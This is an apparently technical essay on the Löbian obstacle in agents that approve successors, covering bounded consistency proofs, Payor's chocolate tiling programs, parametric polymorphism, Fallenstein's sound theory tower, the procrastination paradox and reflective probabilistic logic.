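The upper bound comes from an argument in T about truth. T cannot define truth for all its own sentences, but it can define truth for sentences up to any given complexity, and a proof of n characters can contain only sentences of limited complexity. T proves that every axiom within this range is true and that the rules of inference preserve truth. It then shows in n steps that proofs of size 1, 2, and so on up to n contain only true sentences. Since 0 = 1 is not true, none of these proofs contains it. Each piece of the argument has polynomial length, and so does the whole. Because the argument does not check individual strings, an agent that used it would not have to anticipate its successor's proofs.

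### From contradictions to unsafe actions

A1 needs more than the absence of short contradictions, because a consistent theory can still prove false things about what is safe. Verbrugge and Visser (1994), in *A Small Reflection Principle for Bounded Arithmetic*, provide the stronger result. In the notation used here, they showed that for every sentence φ,

T ⊢ for all k, □(□_k φ → φ).

In words, T proves that each limit k has its own guarantee. Their main theorem is about a theory much weaker than PA, and they list PA among the other theories it applies to. They limit a proof's code number, while we limit its number of characters, but the number of binary digits in the code is proportional to the number of characters. The length of the guarantee for proofs of k characters is polynomial in k.

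The method again relies on partial definitions of truth. T proves that the last line of any proof of at most k characters is true, and φ then follows from "φ is true" by the definition. Verbrugge and Visser note that the proof also works for formulas with a variable, so one guarantee can cover Safe(a) for every action a.

Some proof systems don't have such short proofs of their own soundness. One example is resolution, a simple system for propositional logic that many automated theorem provers use. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) recounts a theorem of Atserias and Bonet that resolution needs exponentially long proofs to show that its own proofs up to a given length are sound. An agent that could reason only by resolution would gain little from a proof limit.

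### A chain of agents

These theorems are published results about formal theories. None of them is about agents that build successors, so their implications for a chain of agents are inferred.

Let C(k) be the length of T's shortest guarantee for proofs of up to k characters. To approve a successor A0 with limit k, A1 needs a limit of at least C(k) plus a fixed amount for the engineering facts about A0's design. A1 doesn't have to consider later generations separately, because A0 would build another agent only on the basis of a proof of at most k characters, which A1's guarantee also covers.

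Suppose A1's limit is a trillion characters and a useful safety proof takes at least a million. The table leaves out the engineering part and shows how the chain continues for three possible overheads.

| Cost of the guarantee, C(k) | Limits of the successors, in order | Successors with a limit of at least a million |
|---|---|---|
| 50^k (checking every string) | 7 | 0 |
| k² | 10^6, 10^3, 31, … | 1 |
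| 10k | 10^11, 10^10, 10^9, … | 6 |

The last two figures are only illustrations. Friedman calls what is known about concrete numbers for actual formal systems "rather unclear" and considers the question important for future research.

The agents in this example run out of proof length, but they all reason in T, so a successor can still prove any theorem whose proof fits within its limit. In the descending sequence of theories, the agents ran out of axioms, and successors lost some theorems altogether.

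The limits may not have to shrink, despite what the table suggests. They must shrink if C(k) is always greater than k, but the known lower bounds are all below k. If C(k) and the engineering part together came to at most k for some k, an agent with that limit could approve an exact copy of itself, and the chain could continue forever. The argument for the lower bound doesn't exclude this, since it shows only that Con(m) needs about n characters, where m is larger than n by the overhead of checking. I think the guarantee is more likely to take many times k characters than fewer than k, because it has to spell out a definition of truth and verify every axiom and rule.

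 That is a guess about constants, though, and no theorem cited here settles it.

The lower bound also applies only to an agent that vouches for all of its successor's short proofs, including any proof of 0 = 1. A guarantee that covers only statements about safety could have a shorter proof.

Giving agents a larger allowance for decisions about successors than for everyday decisions would not by itself stop the shrinking, because an exact copy would have the larger allowance too, and its predecessor would have to vouch for proofs of that length. Similarly, if extra memory will raise A0's limit tenfold after A1 builds it, A1 must vouch for proofs up to the higher limit. The guarantee must cover the longest proof on which A0 will ever act, so a predecessor can approve a successor with a larger limit than its own only if the guarantee is shorter than the proofs it covers.

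A stronger theory makes such short guarantees possible. Pudlák shows that if we add the consistency of T to T as an axiom, the length of the proof of Con(n) shrinks to a constant times log n, because the proof only has to apply the axiom to the numeral for n. Likewise, an agent that reasons in T+1 can vouch for a successor's proofs in T with a proof little longer than the numeral for the successor's limit. The limit can then grow enormously, but the successor has to reason in the weaker theory T.

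The stronger theory need not prove anything new about the subject of the successor's theory. Gödel-Bernays set theory proves exactly the same statements about sets as ZF, yet it can prove that ZF has no contradiction of up to 2_n characters, where 2_n is a tower of n twos, in a number of characters polynomial in n. For n = 5, the tower is 2^65536. ZF's proof of the same statement needs at least a fixed power of 2_n characters. An agent using Gödel-Bernays set theory could therefore approve an agent using ZF with a short proof, but it could not approve a copy of itself that way, because the lower bound also applies to its own theory.

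An agent probably needs long proofs to approve a successor with a stronger theory. Pudlák reports a conjecture that if T proves the consistency of S, then S has no polynomial-length proofs that T is free of contradictions up to length n. A proof of the conjecture would also show that P ≠ NP, so it is likely to be very hard to find. But Pavel Hrubeš found that a suitable theory S can have true but unprovable sentences that can be added to it such that S still has polynomial-length proofs of the extended theory's finite consistency statements.

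*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) questions the value of such guarantees. It imagines a sceptic who accepts only a weak theory and wants to know whether to search for a contradiction in PA. A guarantee much longer than the proofs it rules out may not persuade her that the search is pointless. A1, however, already acts on proofs in T and needs the guarantee only as the missing premise about A0's proofs. A guarantee in T would not protect A1 if T were unsound.

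### When one proof must cover every limit

Every guarantee so far names a limit. A1 may be unable to name one, perhaps because A0's limit will depend on hardware that nobody has built yet. It then needs a single proof in T of the statement

for all k, □_k φ → φ.

Since every proof has some length, this is equivalent to □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem T proves it only if T proves φ. The obstacle therefore still applies in full, even though the successor will have a finite proof limit at every moment.

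Taking φ to be a contradiction shows the connection with Gödel's second theorem. In the bounded theorem of *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, let p(k) be ⊥ for every k, and let f(k) = k.

1. Suppose T ⊢ for all k > k₁, □_k ⊥ → ⊥.
2. By the bounded theorem, T ⊢ for all k > k₂, ⊥.
3. Since ⊥ doesn't mention k, T ⊢ ⊥, so T is inconsistent.

Step 1 in effect supposes that T proves its own consistency. A proof of a contradiction that fits within k characters also fits within any larger limit, so ruling out such proofs for all large k rules them out altogether. The three steps therefore amount to an argument that a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency. The bounded theorem is a published result, but this application of it is an inference. The argument does not apply to a fixed limit K, because □_K ⊥ → ⊥ is only one instance of the statement in step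 1.

Pudlák derives Gödel's theorem in another way, from Friedman's lower bound. If T had one proof that covered Con(n) for every n, it could prove any particular Con(n) by repeating that proof and filling in the numeral, which takes about log n extra characters. For large n, the resulting proof would be shorter than n^ε, the minimum length of any proof of Con(n), so T cannot have a single proof that covers every n.

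A single proof can still cover every limit up to a ceiling M, because the guarantee for M implies the guarantee for every smaller limit. Choosing an enormous M with a short description, such as 10^(10^10), doesn't help, because the lower bound on the proof's length is a power of M, however short M's description in T is.

The theorem of Verbrugge and Visser says that for each k, T *has a proof* of □_k φ → φ, which is easy to confuse with the statement that T cannot prove. Pudlák gives a short argument for the corresponding fact about consistency. Either T is inconsistent and proves everything, or it is consistent and can prove Con(n) by checking every string of up to n characters. T can carry out this argument for all n together, so it needs only about log n characters to prove that it has a proof of Con(n). To conclude Con(n) from this without writing out the longer proof, T would need the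 soundness schema.

Some logicians think that a consistency proof should only have to provide a proof for each instance. *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) describes a procedure that takes any derivation in PA and produces a proof that the derivation contains no contradiction. PA proves that the procedure always works. Gadsby's *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) reports Sergei Artemov's argument that PA thereby proves its own consistency. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) also defends such proofs, but acknowledges that they add no new theorems to PA and that the usual consistency sentence remains unprovable.

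The choice between these meanings of "consistency" changes little for an agent. The agent could use a procedure of this kind to produce a guarantee for whatever limit it faces, but not to approve a successor without a limit. The method also extends to some theories slightly stronger than the agent's own, since Gadsby shows that PA can give such instance-by-instance proofs for some theories that add weakened forms of PA's consistency statement to PA.

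*Working through a small tiling result*, a forum post about programs that approve their successors, says the simplest design fails because it needs one proof of fixed length that covers proofs of every length. The post also remarks that Löb's theorem does not work for a family of separate bounded statements, but doesn't clearly explain why. The reason is that at step 8 of the ordinary proof of Löb's theorem, T has proved only that φ has a proof of some unknown length, and no single statement □_k φ → φ is enough to conclude φ from that.

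## Can an agent trust its successors one proof at a time?

A predecessor that cannot state a limit on its successor's proofs seems to need the whole soundness schema, which T does not prove. Several proposals require less. For example, the predecessor might need to know only that each later successor will come with its own proof of safety, without first proving that such proofs are always correct.

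James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (May 2025) covers a very small case of this. A program must say whether it would like some chocolate and whether it accepts another program, whose source code it can read, as its successor. It should say yes to chocolate, and so should every program in any chain of accepted successors. It should also accept a broad range of successors, including a copy of itself. Payor's programs have no proof limit, so they can find any proof in T.

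### The chocolate problem

A program X is *good* if every program accepts the chocolate in every finite chain that starts with X and in which each program accepts the next. In other words, X accepts the chocolate and accepts only good successors. The definition uses chains to avoid circularity.

We can call Payor's first program DirectBot. It accepts the chocolate, and it accepts Y as its successor if and only if □good(Y). If T is sound, DirectBot is good, because everything it accepts is good. But it does not accept a copy of itself.

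1. To accept its copy, DirectBot needs T ⊢ good(DirectBot).
2. From DirectBot's code, T proves that good(DirectBot) is equivalent to "for every Y, □good(Y) → good(Y)".
3. Let Y be RefuseBot, which refuses chocolate. T proves that RefuseBot is not good, so in T the statement good(RefuseBot) is equivalent to a contradiction, ⊥.
4. If T proved good(DirectBot), it would therefore prove □⊥ → ⊥, and by Löb's theorem it would prove ⊥.

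Payor then weakens the definition. Call X *fine* if it accepts the chocolate and □fine(Y) holds for every successor Y that it accepts. This definition does use the word it defines, but only inside □, so the diagonal lemma supplies a suitable formula. StepBot accepts the chocolate, and it accepts Y if and only if □fine(Y). From its code, T proves that fine(StepBot) is equivalent to

for every Y, □fine(Y) → □fine(Y),

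which is trivially true. So T proves fine(StepBot), and StepBot accepts its copy.

The weaker definition still excludes bad programs. T proves that RefuseBot is not fine, whereas one way of loosening the agents' rule in the 2013 model made T approve every action. If T is sound, every fine program is also good. A fine X accepts the chocolate, and any Y that X accepts is provably fine, so Y is fine and accepts the chocolate too. The same argument applies to every later program in the chain.

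StepBot also accepts every program that DirectBot would accept. Let H be the statement "for every X, □good(X) → □fine(X)", and suppose that T proves good(X). Then T proves that X accepts the chocolate and that every successor X accepts is provably good. If H is provable, those successors are provably fine, and so X is provably fine. This argument can be formalized in T, so T ⊢ □H → H, and Löb's theorem gives H. It follows that DirectBot is fine, so StepBot accepts it as well. The argument assumes that whenever X accepts Y, T can prove that it does, which is true if X reaches its answer by a finite computation.

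StepBot can accept itself, but it depends more heavily on T than DirectBot does. Let T be PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". By Gödel's second theorem, T is consistent if PA is. But T proves □⊥, and so it proves that every program is provably fine. A StepBot that uses this T will accept a program that takes the chocolate itself and then accepts RefuseBot. DirectBot would not, because T can check the short chain from that program to RefuseBot and so proves that the program is not good. StepBot is safe only if its designers are right that T is sound, which StepBot never proves.

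### Is proof length the explanation?

Payor attributes DirectBot's failure to proof length, since one proof of fixed length would have to show that proofs of every length can be trusted. StepBot needs only a fixed-length proof that each new successor will have a safety proof of some length. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* similarly proposes that, in programming languages that let a program inspect and change itself, each change must carry a proof. This makes it possible to prove properties of the whole system even though it keeps changing.

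The diagnosis fits the results on bounded proofs, but the chocolate example doesn't test it. The programs in that example have no proof limit, and StepBot succeeds because the definition of "fine" has a □ where the definition of "good" has none.

The placement of that □ matters a lot, as StepBot's rejection of another program, NestedBot, shows. NestedBot accepts the chocolate, and accepts Y if and only if □□fine(Y), that is, if T proves that a proof of fine(Y) exists. If T is sound, NestedBot is as harmless as StepBot. But StepBot accepts NestedBot only if T proves □□fine(Y) → □fine(Y) for every Y. For RefuseBot, this amounts to □□⊥ → □⊥. If T proved that, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove □⊥, its own inconsistency, which a sound T does not prove. Payor calls the method brittle for this reason, and says it does not enable a program to trust its own theory.

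In the comments on the post, one reader objected that an equation like the one defining "fine" usually has infinitely many solutions, so StepBot might trust exact copies of itself but not programs built on another solution. Payor replied that the self-reference occurs only inside □, and the reader withdrew the objection, because Löb's theorem makes all the solutions provably equivalent. Let E be the statement that two given solutions agree on every program. If T proves E, then "provably fine" means the same under both solutions, so the two definitions agree. T can carry out this argument too, so T ⊢ □E → E, and by Löb's theorem T ⊢ E. The theorem that keeps DirectBot from accepting itself therefore ensures that different versions of StepBot accept one another.

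### Trust that counts down

The chocolate problem comes from an earlier post, *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, which tries several other programs. A program that refuses every successor is good but useless, and one that accepts only exact copies of itself rejects a successor with a trivial change in its code. A more promising program X accepts a successor Y if PA proves "if X is good, then Y is good". This X accepts itself, but it also accepts every other program. If X accepts Y and X is good, then Y is good by the definition of "good". So if PA proves the conditional, the conditional is true, and by Löb's theorem PA proves it for every Y, including RefuseBot.

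Counting steps repairs the rule. X loses in one step if it refuses the chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses the chocolate, and so on. The repaired X accepts the chocolate, and it accepts Y if PA proves that, for every n, if X cannot lose within n steps, then neither can Y. X trivially accepts itself. It is also good if PA is sound. X accepts the chocolate, so it cannot lose in one step. Then no successor it accepts can lose in one step, so X cannot lose within two steps, and so on. Löb's theorem no longer makes the rule accept everything, because if X accepts Y and cannot lose within n + 1 steps, it follows only that Y cannot lose within n steps, and the rule requires n + 1.

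Parametric polymorphism, one of the workarounds in the 2013 tiling paper, also gives up one step at a time. Benja Fallenstein devised it, and it works roughly as follows. Add to PA a symbol κ for some natural number, without saying which, and call the new theory T_κ. For every formula φ, T_κ has the axiom

if κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

Suppose that every agent acts only if T_κ proves that its action will keep the world safe for the next κ steps, and that A1 builds A0, which takes over one step later. Since A0 will act only on such a proof, A1 can infer from the axiom that A0's action really does keep the world safe for κ − 1 steps. A1 can check the step before A0 takes over directly, and this completes the κ steps it had to prove safe. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Both agents use the same theory and the same rule, so the design tiles.

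If PA is true, then T_κ is true for every value of κ, and therefore consistent. This follows by induction. When κ is 0, the new axioms hold trivially. If every theorem is true when κ is n, then the axioms, and so the theorems, are true when κ is n + 1. So if T_κ proves that the world stays safe for κ steps, the world stays safe for any number of steps. T_κ avoids the conflict with Löb's theorem because it proves its own consistency only if κ > 0, and it cannot prove that κ > 0.

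The agent gives up some knowledge about its successors. It cannot prove false the possibility that κ is 0 and its successor's theory is inconsistent. It builds the successor anyway, because its goal covers only κ steps. This limit also restricts the goals it can have. It can aim for "the world is safe for the next κ steps", but not "the task will be done eventually", since the task may be done only after κ steps have passed. An agent that wants to maximise a total has the further difficulty of comparing totals over a period whose length it doesn't know.

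Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (2013) describes a construction that works for similar goals without κ. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's tower, each theory proves, for every sentence, that the sentence is true if the next theory proves it. Their theories were consistent but proved false statements. In Fallenstein's tower, Tₙ is PA plus the axiom that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent unless n codes a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. All these theories are sound if set theory is consistent.

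Trusting the next theory's consistency is enough for a goal such as "the world is never destroyed". Suppose that Tₙ₊₁ proved the goal but the world was destroyed at some time t. If the world is computable, running the computation up to t would give a proof in PA that the world was destroyed, so Tₙ₊₁ would be inconsistent. Successors still lose some theorems, since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and Tₙ₊₁ does not. But Fallenstein shows that from some point on, all the theories have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of strength, because a sequence of ordinals cannot keep decreasing forever.

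### Putting off a task forever

The restriction to goals of this kind avoids a problem that Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox. In their example, an agent wants a certain button pressed and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or it can do nothing and be in exactly the same situation at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will get pressed anyway. Either way the button gets pressed, so it is fine to wait. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the button never gets pressed.

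An agent that reasons in ordinary set theory is immune to the paradox. It cannot prove that its later self's arguments are right, so it cannot justify waiting, and it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle protects the agent here, and any way around it risks bringing the paradox back. According to Fallenstein and Soares, formal versions of the argument had already exposed problems in two attempts to avoid the obstacle.

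Payor's method would fail in the same way for a goal like this. Call a program fine if it presses the button or hands over to a successor that is provably fine, and consider a program W that always waits and hands over to its copy. From W's code, T proves □fine(W) → fine(W), so by Löb's theorem T proves fine(W). W therefore passes the test, although it will never press the button. In the chocolate example, the soundness of T was enough to get from "fine" to "good" because any failure occurs at a particular link in the chain, but here the goal fails even though every program in the chain is fine. Fallenstein's tower avoids the paradox because its theories assert soundness only for statements that a finite computation would refute if they were false, and "someone will press the button" is not such a statement.

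The paradox also arises without formal proofs. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* reconstructs it with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Agent i must press the button if the probability that some later agent presses it is below 1, and otherwise may either press or wait. Suppose the probability that agent i or a later agent presses were below 1. Then the probability that a later agent presses would also be below 1, so agent i would have to press, which contradicts the supposition. So the oracle must give probability 1 to "the button gets pressed" at every step. But the oracle can also consistently report that each particular agent waits.

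A commenter on that post points out that the reasoning is an induction without a base case, since each agent relies on the next and no agent is the last. If the first agent builds in a countdown, the chain must end, and some agent presses the button. The descending sequence of theories in the 2013 model has such a countdown. An agent that reasons in T+7 can justify waiting seven times, after which its successor reasons in T and has to press. A finite universe also ends the chain, but that may not be enough by itself, because an agent that doesn't know it is the last may wait for a successor that never comes.

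Another remedy is to require a continuous utility function, which means that events far enough in the future can change the total only slightly. Suppose pressing the button after t steps is worth 0.9^t. Pressing now is worth 1, and waiting is worth at most 0.9, so the agent presses. More generally, an error in the estimate n steps ahead can change today's estimate by at most 0.9^n, so the agents cannot all go on wrongly expecting a press just because their successors expect one. Without the discount, pressing and waiting are both worth 1 as long as each agent expects a later one to press.

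Discounting also lets agents in Fallenstein's tower compare utilities. In Fallenstein and Soares's design, an agent approves a rewrite only if it has a proof that the rewrite's discounted total utility is at least that of a default action. This holds exactly when, for all times m and n, the rewrite's total up to m, plus the most that could still come after m, is at least the default's total up to n. Each case is a finite calculation if the utilities, the discount factors and the sum of all the discount factors are computable fractions. An agent in the tower can therefore trust its successor's proofs of such statements, and the rewrites can continue indefinitely.

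Not everyone wants to discount the future. The post on reflective oracles raises the question of whether there is any time t such that a wonderful civilisation that lasts t steps and then dies is almost as good as one that lasts forever. Anyone who answers no has a utility function that isn't continuous. One commenter finds the paradox hard to take seriously, because infinite situations seem unlikely and many ways of reasoning fail in them. That seems a fair reason not to expect endless delay in a real machine with a deadline. But the paradox is still a useful test of a theory of self-trust, since a person can see at once that the button gets pressed only if someone presses it.

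### Changing the logic

Two further proposals change what the agent can express about its own conclusions. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, starts with a machine that runs into the Löbian obstacle when an assistant it has built reports a proof of A. One could program the machine to accept □A wherever it accepts A. But the machine might prove "A or □A" without determining which is true. It might also prove that A(n) has a proof for every n, but be unable to prove "for every n, A(n)".

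Weaver handles all these cases with a new predicate, "assertible". A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. One group of axioms gives the expected rules for combining assertibility with "and", "or", "if" and "for every n". Another, called capture, has the form "if A, then A is assertible", and a further axiom makes the system's main axioms assertible. The system then proves that all its theorems are assertible, by going through any proof line by line. It also proves that its consistency is assertible.

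This doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, because the system gets from "A has a proof" only to "A is assertible", and no axiom leads from there to A. Adding an axiom that assertible sentences are true would make the system inconsistent. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L were true, it would be assertible by capture, which contradicts L, so the system proves that L is false. With the added axiom, the system could also prove that L, being false, is not assertible, which is L itself.

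The machine must therefore act on proofs that its condition is assertible, rather than on proofs of the condition itself. Weaver shows that this is safe for arithmetical conditions. If the underlying axioms are true, the system never proves a false arithmetical sentence, or that such a sentence is assertible, or that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on to any fixed depth. However, the system must do without the law of excluded middle ("A or not A") for sentences about assertibility. Long chains of agents are also a problem, because each generation adds a layer of assertibility that no axiom removes. If a successor acts on a proof that A is assertible, its predecessor can conclude only that it is assertible that A is assertible.

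In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) tries to block the derivation of Löb's theorem itself. Several standard logics of knowledge and belief include positive introspection, which means that if an agent believes something, it also believes that it believes it. This is the counterpart of internal necessitation. If the agent can also form self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem follows, and it contradicts the usual axioms that knowledge is true and that beliefs are consistent. Ahrenbach's two logics drop positive introspection. In one, an agent believes φ only if its knowing φ is consistent with its beliefs. In the other, its knowing φ need only be consistent with what it knows.

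Dropping positive introspection is a problem for an agent that acts on proofs, because the logic then doesn't describe the agent's ability to check its own proofs. Ahrenbach is thinking of people, who don't always know that they know something.

More seriously, both logics are inconsistent if they allow the self-referential sentences that Ahrenbach insists on. Both keep the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true, and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. Let λ be the sentence "the agent does not know λ". If the agent knew λ, then λ would be true, and so the agent would not know it. Hence the agent does not know λ. But that is λ itself, so λ is a theorem, and by the rule the agent knows it. This contradiction is a version of the paradox of the knower, and it does not depend on positive introspection. The axiom and the rule together also imply that the agent knows that whatever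 it knows is true, which is the self-trust one would want from such a logic. One could keep both by banning sentences like λ, but Ahrenbach rejects that defence of the standard logics, on the grounds that people can reason about such sentences and any advanced artificial agent will too.

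## Does the obstacle disappear when belief comes in degrees?

Ahrenbach's logics drop internal necessitation. An agent with probabilistic beliefs can keep a slightly weaker form of it, and in April 2013 the mathematician Stuart Armstrong argued that this weakening is enough to block the proof of Löb's theorem.

Let T contain a symbol P for the probabilities that an agent gives to the sentences of T, including sentences about P itself. The counterpart of "φ has a proof" is then "P(φ) is at least 1 − a" for some number a. A probabilistic version of Löb's theorem would be:

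If T ⊢ P(φ) ≥ 1 − a → φ, for some a below 1, then T ⊢ φ.

Armstrong restated the three facts about provability to allow for small errors. Below, a, b and c are positive numbers as small as we like, and quotation marks enclose a statement that the agent considers.

- *Necessitation*: if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ P(φ) ≥ 1 − a.
- *Distribution*: T proves that if P(φ → ψ) ≥ 1 − a and P(φ) ≥ 1 − b, then P(ψ) ≥ 1 − a − b.
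- *Internal necessitation*: T proves that if P(φ) ≥ 1 − a, then P("P(φ) ≥ 1 − a − b") ≥ 1 − c.

The third fact allows the agent to be nearly certain about its own probabilities, but only to within b. To see how this affects the proof, suppose that T ⊢ P(φ) ≥ 0.9 → φ, and let L be a sentence that T proves equivalent to "if P(L) ≥ 0.95, then φ". The reasoning in T then goes as follows.

1. Suppose that P(L) ≥ 0.96. L implies "if P(L) ≥ 0.95, then φ", so the agent gives this conditional a probability of at least 0.96, less a tiny error.
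2. By internal necessitation with b = 0.01, the agent is almost certain that P(L) ≥ 0.95.
3. By distribution, P(φ) is at least 0.96 less a few tiny errors, which is more than 0.9.
4. By the assumption, φ.

T has now proved "if P(L) ≥ 0.96, then φ". The ordinary proof would next conclude L, but L is the claim that φ follows if P(L) is at least 0.95, and T has not proved this for probabilities between 0.95 and 0.96. If b is 0.001, the gap runs only from 0.95 to 0.951, but it closes completely only if b is zero.

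A different proof might still have worked, but Armstrong also found a counterexample. Let F be a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. T proves that F is false, so it proves that P(not F) ≥ 0.95. If T also knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it proves that P(F) ≤ 0.05. It can therefore refute "P(F) ≥ 0.9". A conditional with a false first half is true, so

T ⊢ P(F) ≥ 0.9 → F.

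A probabilistic Löb's theorem would now give T a proof of F. But F is false and T can disprove it, so the theorem fails for any consistent T of this kind.

The same trick does not work for provability. T proves that 0 = 1 is false, but by Gödel's second theorem it cannot prove that 0 = 1 has no proof. An inconsistent theory proves both a sentence and its negation, whereas the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, so they cannot both be high. The counterexample also shows that an agent that knows its probabilities add up this way cannot know their exact values, because if b were zero, Löb's proof would work and T would be inconsistent.

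The counterexample does not rule out the threshold "P(φ) > 0". T may be able to prove P(F) < x for each positive fraction x without being able to prove P(F) = 0, in which case it cannot refute "P(F) > 0". It might therefore still be true that T proves φ whenever it proves "if P(φ) > 0, then φ". Armstrong saw no harm in this, since almost every sentence has some positive probability, and it is not surprising if φ is true when such a weak condition implies it.

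Abram Demski, who worked on these questions at MIRI, gives a more intuitive reason for the failure in *Comparing Payor & Löb*, posted in November 2025. By Löb's theorem, an agent trusts its belief in φ exactly when it believes φ. This is wrong for probabilities, because an agent can think that its estimate for φ is very accurate and also think that φ is very unlikely.

### What the counterexample leaves out

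Refuting the theorem does not yet give an agent a reason to trust anything, because T proves "if P(F) ≥ 0.9, then F" only by proving that P(F) is low.

If a successor will act when it gives Safe(a) a probability of 0.9, its predecessor needs to be able to conclude that Safe(a) is then about 90 per cent likely. This is a claim about conditional probability, and the counterexample does not support it. The plain conditional "if the successor gives Safe(a) a probability of 0.9, then Safe(a)" would be too strong a requirement, since even a good forecaster is wrong about one in ten of the claims she considers 90 per cent likely.

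Armstrong thought that identical probabilistic agents could trust one another to within an arbitrarily small error. But he assumed there was a P that satisfies the three facts and applies to sentences about itself, and he acknowledged that finding a well-defined, computable one was not trivial.

### A probability assignment that describes itself

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz had described a P of this kind a month earlier, in a draft called *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presented the result as a loophole in Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem. Tarski showed that no sufficiently strong, consistent theory can define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true". Christiano proposed giving such sentences probabilities instead of truth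 values.

P is *coherent* if its values could come from a weighted collection of models of T, where P(φ) is the total weight of the models in which φ is true. A coherent P assigns 1 to every theorem of T and 0 to every contradiction, and P(φ) always equals P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).

Ideally, the agent would also know its own probabilities exactly, so that whenever P(φ) = p, it would be certain that P(φ) = p. No coherent P has this property. Let G be the sentence "P(G) < 1". If P(G) were 1, the agent would be certain that P(G) = 1, and so certain that G was false, which would make P(G) equal to 0. If P(G) were less than 1, the agent would be certain of that, and so certain of G, which would make P(G) equal to 1.

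Christiano and his co-authors therefore asked for slightly less. Their reflection principle says that for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The agent knows each of its probabilities to as many decimal places as it likes, but not exactly. Yudkowsky's announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, illustrates this with a probabilistic liar sentence. Let W be the sentence "P(W) < 0.3". If P(W) were below 0.3, the agent would be certain of that, and therefore of W, making P(W) 1. If P(W) were above 0.3, the agent would be certain that W was false, making P(W) 0. So P(W) must be 0.3. The agent is then certain that P(W) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but it cannot tell from the reflection principle which side of 0.3 P(W) is on. The agent assigns a probability of 30 per cent to P(W) being slightly below 0.3, which would make W true, and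 70 per cent to the alternative.

The reflection principle doesn't always determine a single probability for a sentence. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* grew out of an attempt to prove a probabilistic Löb's theorem for sentences that say "this sentence is probably true". Their counterpart in provability logic, Henkin's sentence, is provable. But if H says "P(H) > 0.5", the reflection principle allows P(H) to be 0, 0.5 or 1.

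### Why such an assignment exists

The existence proof resembles the standard proof that every finite game has an equilibrium. The goal is to show that some coherent P describes itself. A coherent assignment Q *describes* P if Q is certain of every true statement of the form a < P(φ) < b. For every coherent P there is such a Q, because we can take a suitable model of T and let the symbol P in it stand for the actual P.

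Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some coherent assignment describes itself, if certain conditions hold. The coherent assignments form a convex and compact set, and so do the assignments that describe a given P. The theorem also requires that if P₁, P₂, … approach P, Q₁, Q₂, … approach Q, and each Qₙ describes Pₙ, then Q describes P.

The reflection principle uses strict inequalities because they carry over to the limit. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then so does Pₙ(φ) for every large enough n. Each of the later Qₙ therefore assigns probability 1 to the statement a < P(φ) < b, and so does Q. An exact statement such as P(φ) = 0.3 would not carry over in this way, because Pₙ(φ) could approach 0.3 without ever reaching it.

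The proof does not construct P, and no program can compute P even roughly. A program that estimated every P(φ) to within 0.1 would separate the theorems of T, which have probability 1, from the sentences that T refutes, which have probability 0. No program can do this for a consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic. Yudkowsky said that calling the Löbian obstacle resolved would require a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that uses it. Logical inductors, which came later, are computable because they only approach good self-knowledge over time.

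### Is the real P outside the theory?

One reader of the announcement objected that the construction brings in an outside language. T has a symbol P, but the assignment P is supposed to describe exists outside T, and the draft did not show that T could define it. The same reader suspected that the main theorem was trivial, since an assignment with only the values 0 and 1 seemed to satisfy it.

The suspicion that the theorem was trivial led to the discovery of a misprint. The printed theorem applied the reflection principle only to sentences that don't mention P, although its proof covered all sentences. The full version does exclude assignments that use only 0 and 1. If a sentence states that its own probability is below 0.5, assigning it 0 makes the agent certain that it is true, and assigning it 1 makes the agent certain that it is false.

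The complaint about definability still stands. T contains no definition of P, and another reader noticed that T's axiom schemas may not mention P either. In set theory, for example, the agent could not use the usual axioms to form the set of all sentences that it considers likely. These limits matter more for a theory of truth than for an agent. An agent's probabilities are a fact about the agent, so it only needs to describe them correctly, not define them. But it also has to compute them, and it cannot compute this P.

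### What the agent still cannot believe about itself

The earlier sentence G, "P(G) < 1", shows how approximate self-knowledge can go wrong. Under the weaker reflection principle, P(G) must be 1, because if it were lower, the agent would be certain of G, which would make P(G) equal to 1. So the agent is certain that P(G) is less than 1, which is false. It is also certain that P(G) is more than 0.9, more than 0.99, and so on. It must therefore believe that P(G) is below 1 by a positive amount smaller than every ordinary fraction.

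Only nonstandard models of arithmetic contain such amounts. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every coherent P that satisfies the reflection principle assigns all its probability to nonstandard models. An agent with such a P therefore cannot avoid nonstandard numbers, although Stevens was wrong to think that they threatened the bounded Löb theorem.

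The agent also cannot believe that it is reliable in general. Let C be the statement that P is coherent and satisfies the reflection principle for every sentence. According to *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, no P for which C is true can give C any probability above zero. This follows from the argument that P(G) = 1, which used only coherence and the reflection principle. The agent can follow that argument too and conclude that if C is true, then P(G) = 1 and G is false. Hence P(C) is at most P(not G), which is 0.

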